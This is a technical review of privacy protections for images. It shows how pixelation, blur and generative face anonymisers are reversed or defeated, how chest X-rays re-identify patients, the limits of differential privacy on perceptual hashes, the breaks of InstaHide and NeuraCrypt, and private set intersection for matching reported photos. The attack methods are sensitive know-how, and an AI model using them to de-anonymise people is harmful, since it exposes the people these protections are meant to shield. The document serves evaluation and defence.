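McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov (2016), in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning*, tested pixelated and blurred photos from two collections of faces. The first contained celebrity portraits of 224 by 224 pixels, which they pixelated in squares of 16 by 16 pixels. They made the photos in the second into videos, uploaded them to YouTube and blurred the faces with its face-blurring tool. They couldn't identify any of the blurred faces by eye.

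| Alteration | Candidates | Guessing | Network on clear photos | Network on altered photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pixelation | 530 | 0.19% | 75.5% | 57.6% |
| YouTube blur | 40 | 2.5% | 95.0% | 57.8% |

Each pixelated portrait still had 14 × 14 = 196 grey values, or 1,568 bits at eight bits each. That is more than a PhotoDNA hash contains, and picking out one person among 530 takes only about 9 bits.

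These figures are dated, because the network was simple even for 2016 and failed to identify a quarter of the clear celebrity portraits. A modern one would probably do better on the altered portraits too. But the test favoured the attacker, who had other photos of every candidate and knew that the right person was among them. For the party photo, that would be realistic for an attacker with the group's membership list.

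### Undoing the alteration

An attacker can also try to restore the face and then give it to an ordinary recognition system. Todt and colleagues distinguish two ways of doing this. Inversion undoes the calculation that altered the face. In the blurred row 195, 155, 85, 45, each number is a known weighted sum of original pixels, so the attacker has four equations for four unknowns and can calculate 200, 180, 60, 40. Reconstruction fills in missing details from knowledge of what faces look like. The pixelated row needs reconstruction because pixelation removes the individual values within each square.

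Blur is harder to invert in practice because software rounds the results, and a strong blur makes neighbouring pixels so similar that rounding can hide the remaining differences. *Privacy Blur* (2025) describes an attack that searches for a picture that matches the published one after the same blur. The attack can reverse blurring functions from standard software libraries if the attacker knows the exact operation and the blurred area. Some libraries use faster approximations of the blur, which also make the attack much harder.

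Todt and colleagues tested whether 15 methods of anonymising faces could be reversed. They trained a network on pairs of clear and altered photos of 4,500 people. An attacker who can run the method on public photos could make similar pairs. The network then restored altered photos of 300 other people, and recognition systems compared the restored photos with different, clear photos of those people.

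Eleven of the 15 methods were at least partly reversible, including blur, pixelation and a black bar over the eyes. Averaged over all the methods, the recognition systems named the right person for 49.2% of the restored faces, against 0.33% for guessing. Two methods only shuffle pixels and are easy to undo, which raises the average. For most methods, training on computer-generated faces worked nearly as well, so the attacker doesn't need photos of real people.

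The four methods that resisted were two versions of k-Same and two generators, DeepPrivacy and CIAGAN. Recognition accuracy on their restored faces never exceeded 15%, but 15% would still be 45 times the rate for guessing. For three of the four, recognition worked better when the attacker skipped the restoring step and compared altered faces with other altered faces, so 15% isn't an upper limit on what an attacker could learn.

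### Faces drawn by a generator

Some generators never receive the original face. DeepPrivacy, for example, deletes it and draws a new one from the surroundings and five key points that mark the pose. The new face can't contain traces of the old one, but it also loses the expression and gaze. Other generators alter the original face. They keep the expression and gaze, which researchers may need to study drivers, for example, but they can also keep some of the person's identity.

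Developers usually test new anonymisation methods with ready-made face recognition systems. Kung, Varanka and Sebe (2025), in *Reverse Personalization*, compared several recent methods in this way, most of them based on diffusion models. On celebrity portraits, one recognition system matched to their originals 0.5% of the faces altered by NullFace, 2.6% of those altered by their own method, 7.5% for FAMS and 19.6% for LDFA. LDFA draws a new face into the gap left by the old one, so most of its matches probably come from what remains around the gap, such as hair and the outline of the head.

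An attacker who trains on an anonymisation method's output can do much better. In *HYDRO*, Rosberg, Štruc and colleagues (2026) trained a separate network to undo each of seven methods, then counted how often five recognition systems found the right person in a collection of video frames.

| Method | Found at a false-match rate of 1 in 1,000 | Found at 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| FIT | 100% | 97% |
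| G2Face | 100% | 89% |
| FaceDancer | 99% | 87% |
| SimSwap | 97% | 79% |
| FIVA | 94% | 72% |
| RiDDLE | 47% | 17% |
| HYDRO | 8% | 2% |

Before the attack, FIVA was among the three methods that hid identity best. HYDRO, the paper's own method, changes the face, adds a little noise to destroy any remaining traces of the original, and uses a diffusion model to clean up the result. The attacker trained on HYDRO's finished output, as a real attacker would.

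The way these methods change a face may explain part of the leak. HYDRO's first network learns to make the new face's embedding point in the opposite direction from the original's. If Anna's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), the ideal replacement has (−0.6, −0.8). A recognition system computes a similarity of −1 and finds no match, but anyone who changes both signs gets Anna's embedding back. Real replacements aren't exact opposites, and the added noise obscures the relation further. But an unusually dissimilar face can identify Anna almost as clearly as an unusually similar one, and a test that checks only for high similarity can't detect this.

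The 8% figure for HYDRO may also understate how much it leaks, because the attacker tried only to redraw the face. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of attack with one that retrains a recognition system on altered faces. Against WDP, another diffusion-based method, the redrawing attack correctly identified the person in 3.1% of the photos, while the retrained system did so in 48.4%.

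The newest methods can also leave structure behind. *On the Importance of Conditioning for Privacy-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2025) tested diffusion models that redraw a person while following guides such as the edges in the original picture. A model trained on pairs of original and altered images picked the right person 68% of the time, but the paper's conclusion doesn't give the number of candidates, so the figure is hard to compare with others. The preserved edges help explain the result, because a model trained only on edge drawings could also find people, without access to the altered images or the software that made them.

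Some anonymisation methods are deliberately reversible. *Secure and reversible face anonymization with diffusion models* (2025) describes one that hides the face from recognition systems and can later restore it well enough to identify the person. A photo altered this way still contains the person's identity, even if the new face looks convincing.

### What a fair test needs

In 2003, Newton and colleagues showed that comparing masked faces only with unmasked photos can make a mask seem more protective than it is. They covered the eyes and nose in 200 photos with a black T-shaped mask and used a recognition program to match the results with the unmasked photos. The program was right for 1%, close to the 0.5% expected from guessing. When they put the same mask on the photos in the program's gallery and retrained it, it was right for 100%.

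In the first test, the program recognised few or no people because the black area made every masked photo very different from every unmasked one, including its own original. Once all photos had the mask, the program could compare the rest of the face. With a black bar over the eyes, it recognised 2% of people in the first test and 100% in the second. Only blacking out the whole face kept recognition at 0% in both tests. The 100% overstates what an attacker could do, because the gallery contained the same photos as the test. Even without masks, the program recognised only a little over 70% of people when the second photo showed a different expression.

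A test report has to state which side of the comparison contains altered photos. Guo and colleagues tested both arrangements for methods that people use to alter their own pictures so that friends still recognise them but face search engines don't. They searched for 192 people in a gallery of 107,676 images. The attacker had trained on 2,048 photos of other people.

| Method | One side altered, ordinary system | One side altered, trained attacker | Both sides altered, ordinary system | Both sides altered, trained attacker |
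|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | 3.1% | 89.6% | 25.5% | 88.5% |
| WDP | 0.5% | 48.4% | 68.2% | 62.0% |
| PerceptFace | 3.6% | 82.3% | 91.7% | 91.1% |
| Protego | 2.6% | 88.0% | 2.6% | 91.1% |

PerceptFace gives each person much the same new identity in every photo, so an ordinary system can link two altered photos without any training, even though the method looks safe in the first column. In the earlier example of the dating site and the patients' forum, the repeated identity would link the two accounts as reliably as the person's real face.

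The attack model used in a test also has to be well trained. Guo and colleagues tried to redraw faces protected by MinusFace and PartialFace, two "privacy-preserving" face recognition models that scramble the picture before it reaches the server. With the training settings from the original MinusFace study, the redrawn faces almost never passed a commercial recognition service. After two standard changes to the training, 99.8% passed for MinusFace and 100% for PartialFace.

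The face recognition system used in a test also needs checking. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) examined the published test code of 13 methods that make small changes to pixels to confuse face recognition. Recognition systems normally rotate and crop a face to a standard position first, but none of the code for methods published after 2021 did this. Nine methods copied their thresholds from the same table, although those thresholds didn't suit their tests. Correcting the test changed one method's result by 25.2 percentage points, enough to change the published ranking.

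Results from different papers are rarely comparable. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed over 100 papers and found that they used more than 60 datasets and 20 measures. It proposes a common score, but the privacy part uses three ready-made recognition systems that haven't been trained on altered faces, so Newton's T-shaped mask could still look safe.

A useful test for the support group would use an attacker who has the same software and has trained on its output. The attacker would search for people in a gallery of known size, whose photos were taken on a different day from the altered ones. The group would report the attacker's results alongside those for clear photos and for guessing. It would also have to decide whether other altered photos of the same people are likely to be online.

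### What remains outside the face

Even a perfect face replacement changes only part of the photo. HYDRO leaves hair, clothes, hats and the background unchanged, which Rosberg and colleagues present as an advantage because the picture stays useful.

Programs can recognise people from their bodies and clothes. *Low-Latency Video Anonymization for Crowd Anomaly Detection* (2024) masked the whole bodies of pedestrians in street pictures. A system that ranks pictures by how likely they are to show the same pedestrian scored 0.83 on the originals, where 1 is perfect, and 0.015 on the masked ones. Also masking bags and other things people were carrying lowered the score to 0.006.

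Replacing the whole body with a generated one is harder to evaluate, because the systems used to test whether a person can still be recognised rely heavily on colour. *Context-Aware Full Body Anonymization using Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) found that a slight change of colour can be enough to mislead them. A low recognition score may therefore mean only that the person's jacket is now a different shade, and someone who knows the person might still recognise them.

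*Generative Video Anonymization* (2026) describes a more thorough test. It uses separate attackers to recognise people from their general appearance, after they have changed clothes, and from the way they walk. Another attacker predicts sex, age group, hair and clothing colours, and the test compares its success with the agreement expected by chance. The test also separates searches for a person at the same moment from searches at a later one. Its main results come from the later searches, which are closer to finding someone in the street on another day.

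The same-moment test matters more for the party photo. If another guest posts an unblurred picture taken a minute later, anyone can look for the same shirt at the same table, without face recognition. The blur then doesn't protect anyone the second photo shows clearly, and the group can't control what its guests post.

Companions can also narrow the search. Suppose one member's partner, who isn't in the group, appears unblurred in the photo. A face search finds the partner's name, and the partner's public profile lists 300 friends. With so few candidates, even a weak trace of the blurred face could identify the right person. McPherson and colleagues mention work by Oh and colleagues that combined unblurred body cues and context from several social media photos to recognise untagged people.

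Cameras and phones often store the date, time and location in the photo file, and software that changes only the face may leave them there. Someone could then identify the party by matching the time and place to a public list of events. A careful publisher would remove this information, crop the background where possible and check which other photos of the event are already public.

### Matching X-rays to patients

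A medical image can identify someone even if it has no face, clothes or background. Hospitals often publish chest X-rays without names so that researchers can train diagnostic software. *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature* (2021) describes a network trained to tell whether two chest X-rays show the same patient. The study used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients.

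The network was right for 95.55% of the pairs, with an AUROC of 99.4%. When it searched for the X-ray most similar to a given one, the result came from the same patient 99.63% of the time. It could still recognise patients from X-rays taken ten or more years apart.

The search is much more dangerous to patients than the pairwise comparison because it only has to rank the right patient first. If the network were wrong equally often about matching and non-matching pairs, comparing one X-ray with one from each of the 30,805 patients would produce about 1,370 false matches.

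To name a patient, the attacker needs another X-ray whose patient they already know, for example from a leaked hospital file or an insurance claim. They could then find the same person's pictures in the public collection and read any diagnosis published with them. Matching can also link a patient's records in two collections that were each published without names.

In *X-ray Recognition*, Liang (2023) trained a network much as one would train a face recognition system, to place X-rays of the same patient close together and those of different patients far apart. Liang also found it surprisingly accurate on public collections. These collections make the training easy because they often include several X-rays of one patient from different visits, linked by a number. Researchers need those links to study how a disease develops, so a hospital can't simply remove them. Liang also cites work showing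 that networks can read a patient's age, sex and race from chest X-rays. An attacker without a second X-ray of the patient could use these details to narrow down the candidates.

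## Adding noise or scrambling, and what can then be guaranteed

A good test result, like TrustCLIP's, shows only that the known attacks failed, whereas a guarantee limits, under stated assumptions, how well any attack can do, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Most guarantees need randomness. Random noise makes the outcome of a candidate test uncertain, and developers can calculate how uncertain.

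### Local differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one input can change the odds of an output. In the local version, the phone adds the noise before it sends anything, so users don't have to trust the server. Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, give the usual definition. A randomised method M satisfies ε-local differential privacy if, for any two photos x and x′ and any set S of outputs,

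Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) is in S]

Suppose a blackmailer considers two photos equally likely to be the source of a record. Seeing the record can shift the odds to at most e^ε to 1 in favour of either photo. That is about 2.7 to 1 when ε is 1, and about 22,000 to 1 when ε is 10. No later calculation on the record can push the odds past this limit, even with better image generators.

The simplest way to achieve this is randomised response, which survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. Respondents usually tell the truth, but sometimes give the opposite answer at random, so nobody can hold an answer against them. If a phone flips a bit with probability f, the relation in *PrivMin* (2017), a paper on private hashing, becomes

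ε = ln((1 − f) / f)

### Flipping the bits of a PDQ hash

With a flip probability of 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so ε is ln 9, or about 2.2 per bit. These values add up to about 562 over the 256 bits of a PDQ hash. The odds could then rise to e^562 to 1, a number with 245 digits, so the guarantee is useless.

If the total privacy loss (epsilon) is limited to 10, each of the hash's 256 bits is allowed only 0.039, which requires a flip probability of about 0.49. The noisy copy then differs from its source in 125.5 bits on average, while an unrelated photo differs in 128, with a standard deviation of 8. A threshold loose enough to catch half of the true copies would also accept about 38% of unrelated photos, so the list would protect the photos but could no longer be used to find copies of them.

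| Flip probability | ε for the whole hash | Average distance from the true hash | Most information the noisy hash can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 562 | 26 bits | 136 bits |
| 0.3 | 217 | 77 bits | 30 bits |
| 0.45 | 51 | 115 bits | 1.9 bits |
| 0.49 | 10 | 125.5 bits | 0.07 bits |

The last column is 256 · (1 − H(f)), where H is the same function as in Fano's inequality. At a flip probability of 0.1, the noisy hash can still carry more information than a NeuralHash value. At 0.3, it can carry at most 30 bits on average, which would make it harder to reconstruct an unknown photo.

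However, the noise would barely hinder the blackmailer who has the photo. With a flip probability of 0.3, a threshold of 86 bits would still recognise about 90% of exact copies, and it would wrongly accept only about one unrelated photo in 10 million if the bits behave like coin tosses. A thumbnail whose hash differs from the original's by 18 bits would match about 60% of the time.

Replacing bit flipping with a cleverer method can't remove this conflict. Under ε-local differential privacy, the share of true copies that any test finds is at most e^ε times the share of unrelated photos it wrongly accepts. Kazempourradi and colleagues estimated that a service with millions of pictures needs a false-match rate of at most one in 10 million. Finding 90% of copies at that rate requires e^ε to be at least 9 million, which means an ε of at least 16. If a blackmailer and a platform hold the same noisy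 list, noise therefore can't stop the blackmailer from recognising a photo while still letting the platform recognise it.

### Averaging repeated releases

If the phone adds fresh noise every time it sends the same hash, an attacker can combine the copies. With a flip probability of 0.1 and five copies, a majority vote gets each bit wrong less than 1% of the time, or about two bits in a 256-bit hash.

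Stronger noise only delays this. At a flip probability of 0.49, one copy is almost useless. But if someone has 100 copies and a candidate photo, the average distance is about 125.5 for the right photo and 128 for an unrelated one, with a spread of 0.8 instead of the 8 for a single copy. The ε values of the releases add up as those of the bits do, so 100 releases with an ε of 10 each have a total ε of 1,000.

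The phone could instead add noise once and reuse the result. Anyone with two databases could then link the identical noisy hashes. Reusing the result also wouldn't help someone who reports several nearly identical shots, because each shot gets its own noise. If the phone calculated the noise from the photo, anyone with the photo could calculate it too.

### The bit-flipping defence for perceptual hashes

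Madden and colleagues proposed flipping a random share of the bits as a defence against reconstruction, without calculating an ε. In their text, they report that flipping even 10% made the reconstruction "quite different from the original image". Their evidence is a set of example portraits rebuilt from PhotoDNA hashes. The scores they give for varied photos don't show the same effect:

| Share of bits flipped | SSIM, PhotoDNA | SSIM, PDQ | SSIM, NeuralHash |
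|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The average pixel error and LPIPS at 10% are also the same as without the defence, to two decimals, for all three hashes. The reconstructions from PDQ and NeuralHash were already poor, so noise could do little more damage. The PhotoDNA result is more surprising, because flipping 10% of its bits changes at least one bit in about 57% of its 144 numbers, and a flipped leading bit changes a number by 128. The row for 10% may repeat the undefended results by mistake.

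They don't say whether the attacker's network had trained on flipped hashes, as a real attacker's would. The privacy guarantee also depends on how the software picks the bits to flip. If it always flips exactly 26 of PDQ's 256 bits, instead of deciding separately for each bit, ε is infinite, because an attacker could rule out every candidate whose hash isn't exactly 26 bits away from the flipped one.

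### Privacy that depends on distance

Local differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two photos, even a portrait and a landscape. Metric privacy is a compromise that requires less protection the more the photos differ. *FedXDS* (2026), which applies it to image data, requires that

Pr[M(x) is in S] ≤ e^(ε · d(x, x′)) · Pr[M(x′) is in S] + δ

where d is the distance between the photos and δ is a small allowance for failure. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) adopts the same idea for text embeddings, because ordinary local privacy often makes them useless.

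Bit flipping already satisfies this definition with Hamming distance as d. At a flip probability of 0.1, the odds between two versions of a photo whose hashes differ in two bits are at most 81 to 1, while the odds between two unrelated photos can reach 9^128 to 1. An attacker would therefore have no trouble telling which photo someone reported, which is what Take It Down needs to keep secret, and only some trouble telling which version of it they reported.

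For a face template of length 1 with 512 numbers, one standard method adds noise in a random direction with an average length of 512/ε. At an ε of 10, the noise is about 51 times as long as the template, which is too much for recognition to work. Noise as long as the template leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.71 to the original, enough for a match, but requires an ε of 512. Two strangers' templates are typically about 1.4 apart, so at that ε the limit on the odds is about e^724 to 1.

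Metric privacy works best where a short distance means a harmless difference. On a map, it can hide which house someone is in while revealing the city. *A Graph-Based Framework for Extending Metric Differential Privacy Mechanisms* (2026) notes that metric privacy's advantage over ordinary differential privacy is less clear without a meaningful distance. Pixel distance is a poor guide to what people want to hide, because changing one digit of the hospital letter in the kitchen photo moves the photo only slightly, while dimming the lights moves it a long way.

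### Noise in pixels and faces

Cao and colleagues designed LDP-Slicing for pictures that a server should still be able to classify. It first removes the coarse pattern of light and dark, so that people can't easily make out the picture. It then writes each colour pixel as 24 bits and randomly flips some of them, with a lower chance of flipping the bits that matter more. If ε is 10 per pixel, their formula gives the most important brightness bit a 17% chance of being flipped and the least important colour bit a 48% chance.

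The guarantee applies only to individual pixels. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) illustrates this with a version of the Mona Lisa made of two characters, some of them swapped at random. Nobody can be sure of any one character, but an analysis of the whole picture remains fairly accurate. An ε of 10 per pixel adds up to 100,000 for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be alike, so an attacker can average them to reduce the noise, much as they could average repeated releases.

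Cao and colleagues also derive a limit on identifying the person. If an attacker has to decide between two equally likely answers, the chance of being right exceeds 50% by at most

½ · tanh(ε / 2)

This is correct when ε covers the whole picture, but the proof for LDP-Slicing covers only a single pixel. The server's own success is also a warning sign, because by the same formula a face recognition system that gets 99% of such decisions right needs an ε of at least 4.6 for the whole picture.

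Other methods add noise after simplifying the face. *Towards Privacy-preserving Photorealistic Self-avatars in Mixed Reality* (2025) compares its own method, AvatarLDP, with three of them. PixelDP pixelates the picture and adds noise to each square. MetricSVD keeps only the strongest patterns in the picture and adds noise to those, so the result looks blurred. IdentityDP adds noise to the identity features from which a generator draws a new face. IdentityDP works well with ArcFace features but fails when its assumptions don't hold. Its guarantee doesn't cover anything that reaches the published picture without passing through those features, such as the background.

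### Testing a claimed epsilon

Some researchers estimate ε from a generator's output instead of proving it. In *Picture the Epsilon*, Zareian Jahromi, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of doing this on artificial data with a known ε. In one test, every person had the same distribution of outputs, so the true ε was 0, but two of the methods still gave large values. A third, which converts a classifier's error rates directly into an ε, often returned infinity even though the classifier was barely better than guessing.

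In the valid version of that third method, the tester uses one set of outputs to choose the people to compare, the classifier and its threshold, then measures the errors once on outputs not used before. These errors, with an allowance for chance, give a lower limit on ε. If the limit is above the value the developer promised, the promise is false. If it is below, the test is inconclusive, and Zareian Jahromi and colleagues stress that this result doesn't prove the developer's method private.

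Such tests also need a lot of data. If a classifier makes no errors in 30 trials, its true error rate could still be about 10%, so the test can show only that ε is at least about 2.2. Proving that ε is above 10 would take tens of thousands of outputs.

### Limits on reconstruction

An attacker who can tell two photos apart may still be unable to reconstruct either one. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (Balle, Cherubin and Hayes, 2022) considers an attacker who has a trained model and knows all of its training data except one item. It shows that the attacker can often reconstruct that item, but that differential privacy can prevent this with little loss of accuracy.

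Their notion of reconstruction robustness sets a limit on the probability that any attack gets within a chosen error of the original. In the simplest case, the limit is

P(success) ≤ κ · e^ε

where κ is the chance that the best blind guess is close enough. In other words, κ is the attacker's baseline. The reasoning also holds for a noisy hash. Differential privacy allows an attack to succeed at most e^ε times as often as it would on the output of some fixed, unrelated photo, and that output says nothing about the original.

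The guarantee then depends on κ, and so on what the attacker already knows. If a blind guess succeeds once in a billion tries, an ε of 10 keeps the attacker's chance of success below 0.003%. If the attacker knows that the photo is one of 50 in a stolen album, κ is at least 2%, and with the same ε the formula no longer rules out certain success.

Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derived a limit on the error itself, for feature maps and similar encodings with random noise. For any attack,

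average squared error per pixel ≥ 1 / (F + P)

F measures how strongly the encoding reacts to small changes in the pixels, compared with the noise. P measures how much the attacker already knows before seeing the encoding. Suppose the brightness of a pixel varies between photos with a standard deviation of 64 levels, and the phone sends it with noise of the same size. Then F and P are both 1/64², and the typical error is at least 64/√2, or about 45 levels. If the phone sends 100 copies, each with fresh noise, F is 100 times as large and the minimum error falls to about 6 levels.

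The formula assumes that the probabilities of photos change smoothly, which isn't true of real photos. Maeng and colleagues therefore added noise to the photos themselves and used a neural network to estimate P. The limit held in their tests with that noise, but with a 25th as much, an attack did better than the limit should allow. The estimate of P had apparently understated what an attacker could know. The limit is also an average, so some photos may be much easier to reconstruct.

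Maeng and colleagues tested how noise affects accuracy on small photos in ten classes. Without protection, a network was right for 92.7% of them. With noise at one fixed privacy level, accuracy fell to 10.7%, about the same as guessing, if the phone ran only the first layer. Training the network to cope with the noise and shrinking the features before sending them raised it to 74.4%. If the phone ran more layers, accuracy reached 91.4% to 92.4%. A classifier can do this well despite a large average pixel error because the subject of a photo depends on a few features out of thousands of values. They say their limit doesn't protect against attribute inference.

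### Limits without noise

The first formula gives a limit of zero for encodings without noise, even when they discard most of the photo. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, fixed this by separately treating each direction in which photos can vary.

Suppose a photo has two unrelated pixels, and the prior contributes 1 for each. The encoding transmits the left pixel precisely, contributing 100, and drops the right one. The older formula averages the contributions first and gives 1 / (50 + 1), or about 0.02. The newer one averages the errors for each pixel, 1/101 and 1/1, and gives about 0.5. As the noise disappears, the left pixel's error goes to zero but the right pixel's stays at 1, so the newer formula's limit remains about 0.5.

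This should have some bearing on PDQ too, though Hwang and colleagues didn't test it. PDQ keeps one number for each of only 256 waves out of 4,096, and computes its bits from those numbers alone, so an attacker can't learn more from the bits than from the numbers. The finer waves remain at least as uncertain as they would be for someone who knew the coarse ones exactly. How uncertain that is depends on the prior.

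Their limits held in all the main tests, on small photos and handwritten digits. The researchers also extended the limits to LPIPS, but those versions were looser and changed little as the encoding discarded more. The noise-free limits depend on judging which directions the encoding drops. When the researchers counted too many nearly lost directions as lost, attacks broke the limit.

The handwritten digits show why a single safe value is hard to find. Identifying which of the ten digits a picture shows takes 3.3 bits, and the average of all pictures of that digit often looks much like the original. Any encoding that lets a classifier read the digit therefore allows a fairly good reconstruction. Photos of cats vary too much for their average to serve as a reconstruction.

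### InstaHide

Because strong noise is so costly, some researchers have tried scrambling, which changes a picture so that people can't read it but a neural network can still learn from it. InstaHide, from 2020, was meant to let people share private photos for training. It has three steps:

1. Take two private photos and several public ones, four in the strongest recommended version.
2. Blend them with random weights.
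3. Flip the sign of each pixel value at random. The values run from −1 to 1, so 0.3 may become −0.3.

The scheme won a Bell Labs prize. Its developers published a challenge containing 5,000 scrambled pictures made from 100 private photos. Carlini, Deng and colleagues then recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 photos in under an hour (*Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?*, 2020).

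Flipping signs at random hides little, because it leaves the size of each value unchanged. The blending failed because each private photo was part of about 100 scrambled pictures. Carlini and colleagues trained a network on other images to tell whether two scrambled pictures had a private photo in common, and it was right 91% of the time. They used it to group the pictures, then solved for the photo that each group shared. The public photos differed from one picture to the next and largely averaged out, like fresh noise in repeated releases. Blending in more public photos made the attack work better.

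Releasing each photo only once wasn't safe either. If the attacker had the collection of public photos, a second attack could identify the ones used in a blend and subtract them. In a test with three public photos per blend, it found all three in 69% of cases and could then recover the private photo almost perfectly.

### NeuraCrypt

NeuraCrypt was designed for hospitals that want to publish X-rays for research. It cuts each X-ray into patches, passes every patch through a neural network with secret random weights, adds a code for the patch's position and shuffles the patches. The same network encodes every X-ray, so it works as a key. *NeuraCrypt* (2021) warns that its tests aren't enough to prove privacy, and the developers published a challenge for attackers.

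In the first part of the challenge, the attacker has to match a set of original X-rays to their scrambled versions, which are in a different order. Carlini, Garg and colleagues (2021), in *NeuraCrypt is not private*, matched all 14,643 correctly in under six hours on one machine. Their first matching was about 2% correct. They used this matching to work out how the patches had moved, which raised the figure to about 50%, and then to 100%. The attack also recovered the secret network, so it would work on X-rays that the hospital scrambled later.

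NeuraCrypt's developers replied that nobody with the originals would need to attack the scrambled versions. They argued that the second part of the challenge, which remained unsolved, is the realistic case because the attacker has only the scrambled X-rays and similar public ones. Carlini and colleagues answered that an attacker could have an X-ray taken at the hospital to obtain an original. They calculated that about 60 pairs of original and scrambled X-rays are enough to determine the scrambling network, but conceded that they had no attack on scrambled pictures alone.

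The two sides were arguing about different aims. The result shows that NeuraCrypt fails the candidate test, which matters to a patient whose X-ray someone else already has. It doesn't show that a stranger with only the published data could reconstruct an X-ray, but the hospital can't withdraw that data if somebody later finds a way to do that.

A newer scheme, *Bit-ViP* (2026), scrambles pictures by their bits. Its developers, like InstaHide's, tested it against known attacks, namely networks trained to reverse the scrambling and an attacker who counts how often each pixel value occurs. Roughly equal counts are a weak sign of safety. Combining every photo with the same secret random pattern would also produce them, but an attacker could cancel the pattern by combining two of the scrambled photos.

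### The limit on encoding each photo separately

In the InstaHide paper, Carlini and colleagues also proved a limit for every scheme of this type. In their setting, the attacker chooses two photos with the same label, such as two X-rays without signs of disease. The defender encodes one, and the attacker has to say which.

Suppose the encodings are good enough to train classifiers for many unrelated yes-or-no properties, such as whether the patient is over 60 or has an implant. An attacker who can encode other photos can train these classifiers and apply them to the unknown encoding. If the two X-rays differ in 25 properties, each classifier is right 75% of the time, and the errors are independent, a majority vote identifies which X-ray was encoded 99.7% of the time. Encodings this useful therefore can't make the two photos indistinguishable.

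The proof has premises, and each one suggests a way out:

- **Many tasks.** An encoder built for one task could send only the diagnosis, which hides everything else. But a scheme that hides which photo it encoded and still supports accurate classification must contain a nearly perfect classifier. The hospital would then have little reason to share data for training one.
- **Separate encoding.** If a hospital encodes its whole collection together, the proven advantage is far smaller. For 1,000 photos it is only about 0.03 percentage points above guessing.
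- **No secret key.** The original proof lets the attacker run the encoder. In the NeuraCrypt paper, Carlini and colleagues extend it to schemes with a key, provided the attacker can get chosen photos encoded.
- **Telling photos apart.** The proof doesn't rule out an encoding that nobody can turn back into a photo. Maeng, Hwang and their colleagues aim for this weaker goal.
- **A single message.** Whoever receives an encoding can reuse it in any number of calculations. Cryptographic protocols in which both sides exchange several messages can restrict the receiver to one agreed result.

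## Comparing photos under encryption

A service that adds noise to a hash or embedding, or scrambles it, still shares a weakened copy. It could instead keep the hash or embedding hidden from the other side and reveal only the result of the comparison. A platform working with Take It Down would then learn which of its own photos people had reported, and nothing about the other entries on NCMEC's list.

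### Matching two lists without exchanging them

Private set intersection (PSI) is a protocol that lets two parties learn which items they share and nothing about the rest. The classic version, which *Implementing PSI* (Trieu, 2025) explains step by step, relies on the fact that two powers can be applied in either order, so (x^a)^b equals (x^b)^a.

Suppose NCMEC's list contains three hashes, written here as 12, 25 and 28, and the platform's photos have the hashes 12, 2 and 4. NCMEC's secret exponent is 3 and the platform's is 5. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 47, so NCMEC's 12³ = 1,728 becomes 36.

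1. The platform raises its numbers to the 5th power and sends the results, 14, 32 and 37.
2. NCMEC raises these to the 3rd power and returns 18, 9 and 34.
3. NCMEC also raises its own hashes to the 3rd power and sends 36, 21 and 3 in random order.
4. The platform cancels its own exponent in the numbers from step 2. Here, raising them to the 14th power does this and gives 36, 8 and 17.
5. The number 36 appears in both sets, so the platform knows that someone reported its first photo.

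The platform also learns that NCMEC has two other entries, but not what they are. NCMEC learns only that the platform has three photos. With numbers this small, anyone could find the exponents by trial, so real systems use very large numbers or elliptic curves. They also apply a cryptographic hash to each item first.

If the two sides exchanged cryptographic hashes, the platform could keep NCMEC's list and test candidate photos against it indefinitely. In the example, the platform still has the numbers 21 and 3, but it can't test a photo against them unless NCMEC applies its exponent.

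Private set intersection (PSI) for exact matches is fast and exchanges little data. In Trieu's comparison of protocols for two lists of 256 items, the more efficient ones need a few tens of kilobytes and a fraction of a second.

### Why near matches cost more

Even PDQ hashes that differ in one bit become unrelated numbers when raised to a power, so the protocol above would miss most resized copies.

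The platform can't feasibly add every hash within 31 bits of each photo's hash to its list, because there are about 10^40 of them per photo. Protocols for near matches, called fuzzy PSI, therefore usually compare the hashes pair by pair.

*xDup* (Rausch, Chatel and Lueks, 2026) is one such protocol, built for aid organisations that want to know whether a person has already registered elsewhere. It uses oblivious transfer, in which one side offers two messages and the other picks one without revealing which. Suppose the platform has the code 101 and NCMEC has 001. For each bit, NCMEC picks a random number, here 5, 2 and 7, and prepares the messages so that the platform receives this number if the two bits agree and the number plus 1 if they differ. The platform receives 6, 2 and 7, which add up to 15, while NCMEC's numbers add up to 14. The difference is the Hamming distance, 1, but neither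 side knows both sums. In a second transfer, NCMEC prepares a list of yes-or-no answers, and the platform picks the one for its own sum, learning only whether the distance is within the threshold.

Comparing one 256-bit code with a million others this way took 8.7 seconds on a fast connection and 311 megabytes of traffic. The time and traffic don't depend on the threshold, so they should be about the same for PDQ hashes. But they do grow with the number of pairs, and Hawkes and colleagues point out that services like Instagram store billions of pictures. At the same rate, checking one reported hash against a billion photos would take 2.4 hours and over 300 gigabytes. Doing this for all 273,000 images and videos reported to Take It Down in 2025 would take about 75 years and 89,000 terabytes. More machines would shorten the time but not reduce the traffic.

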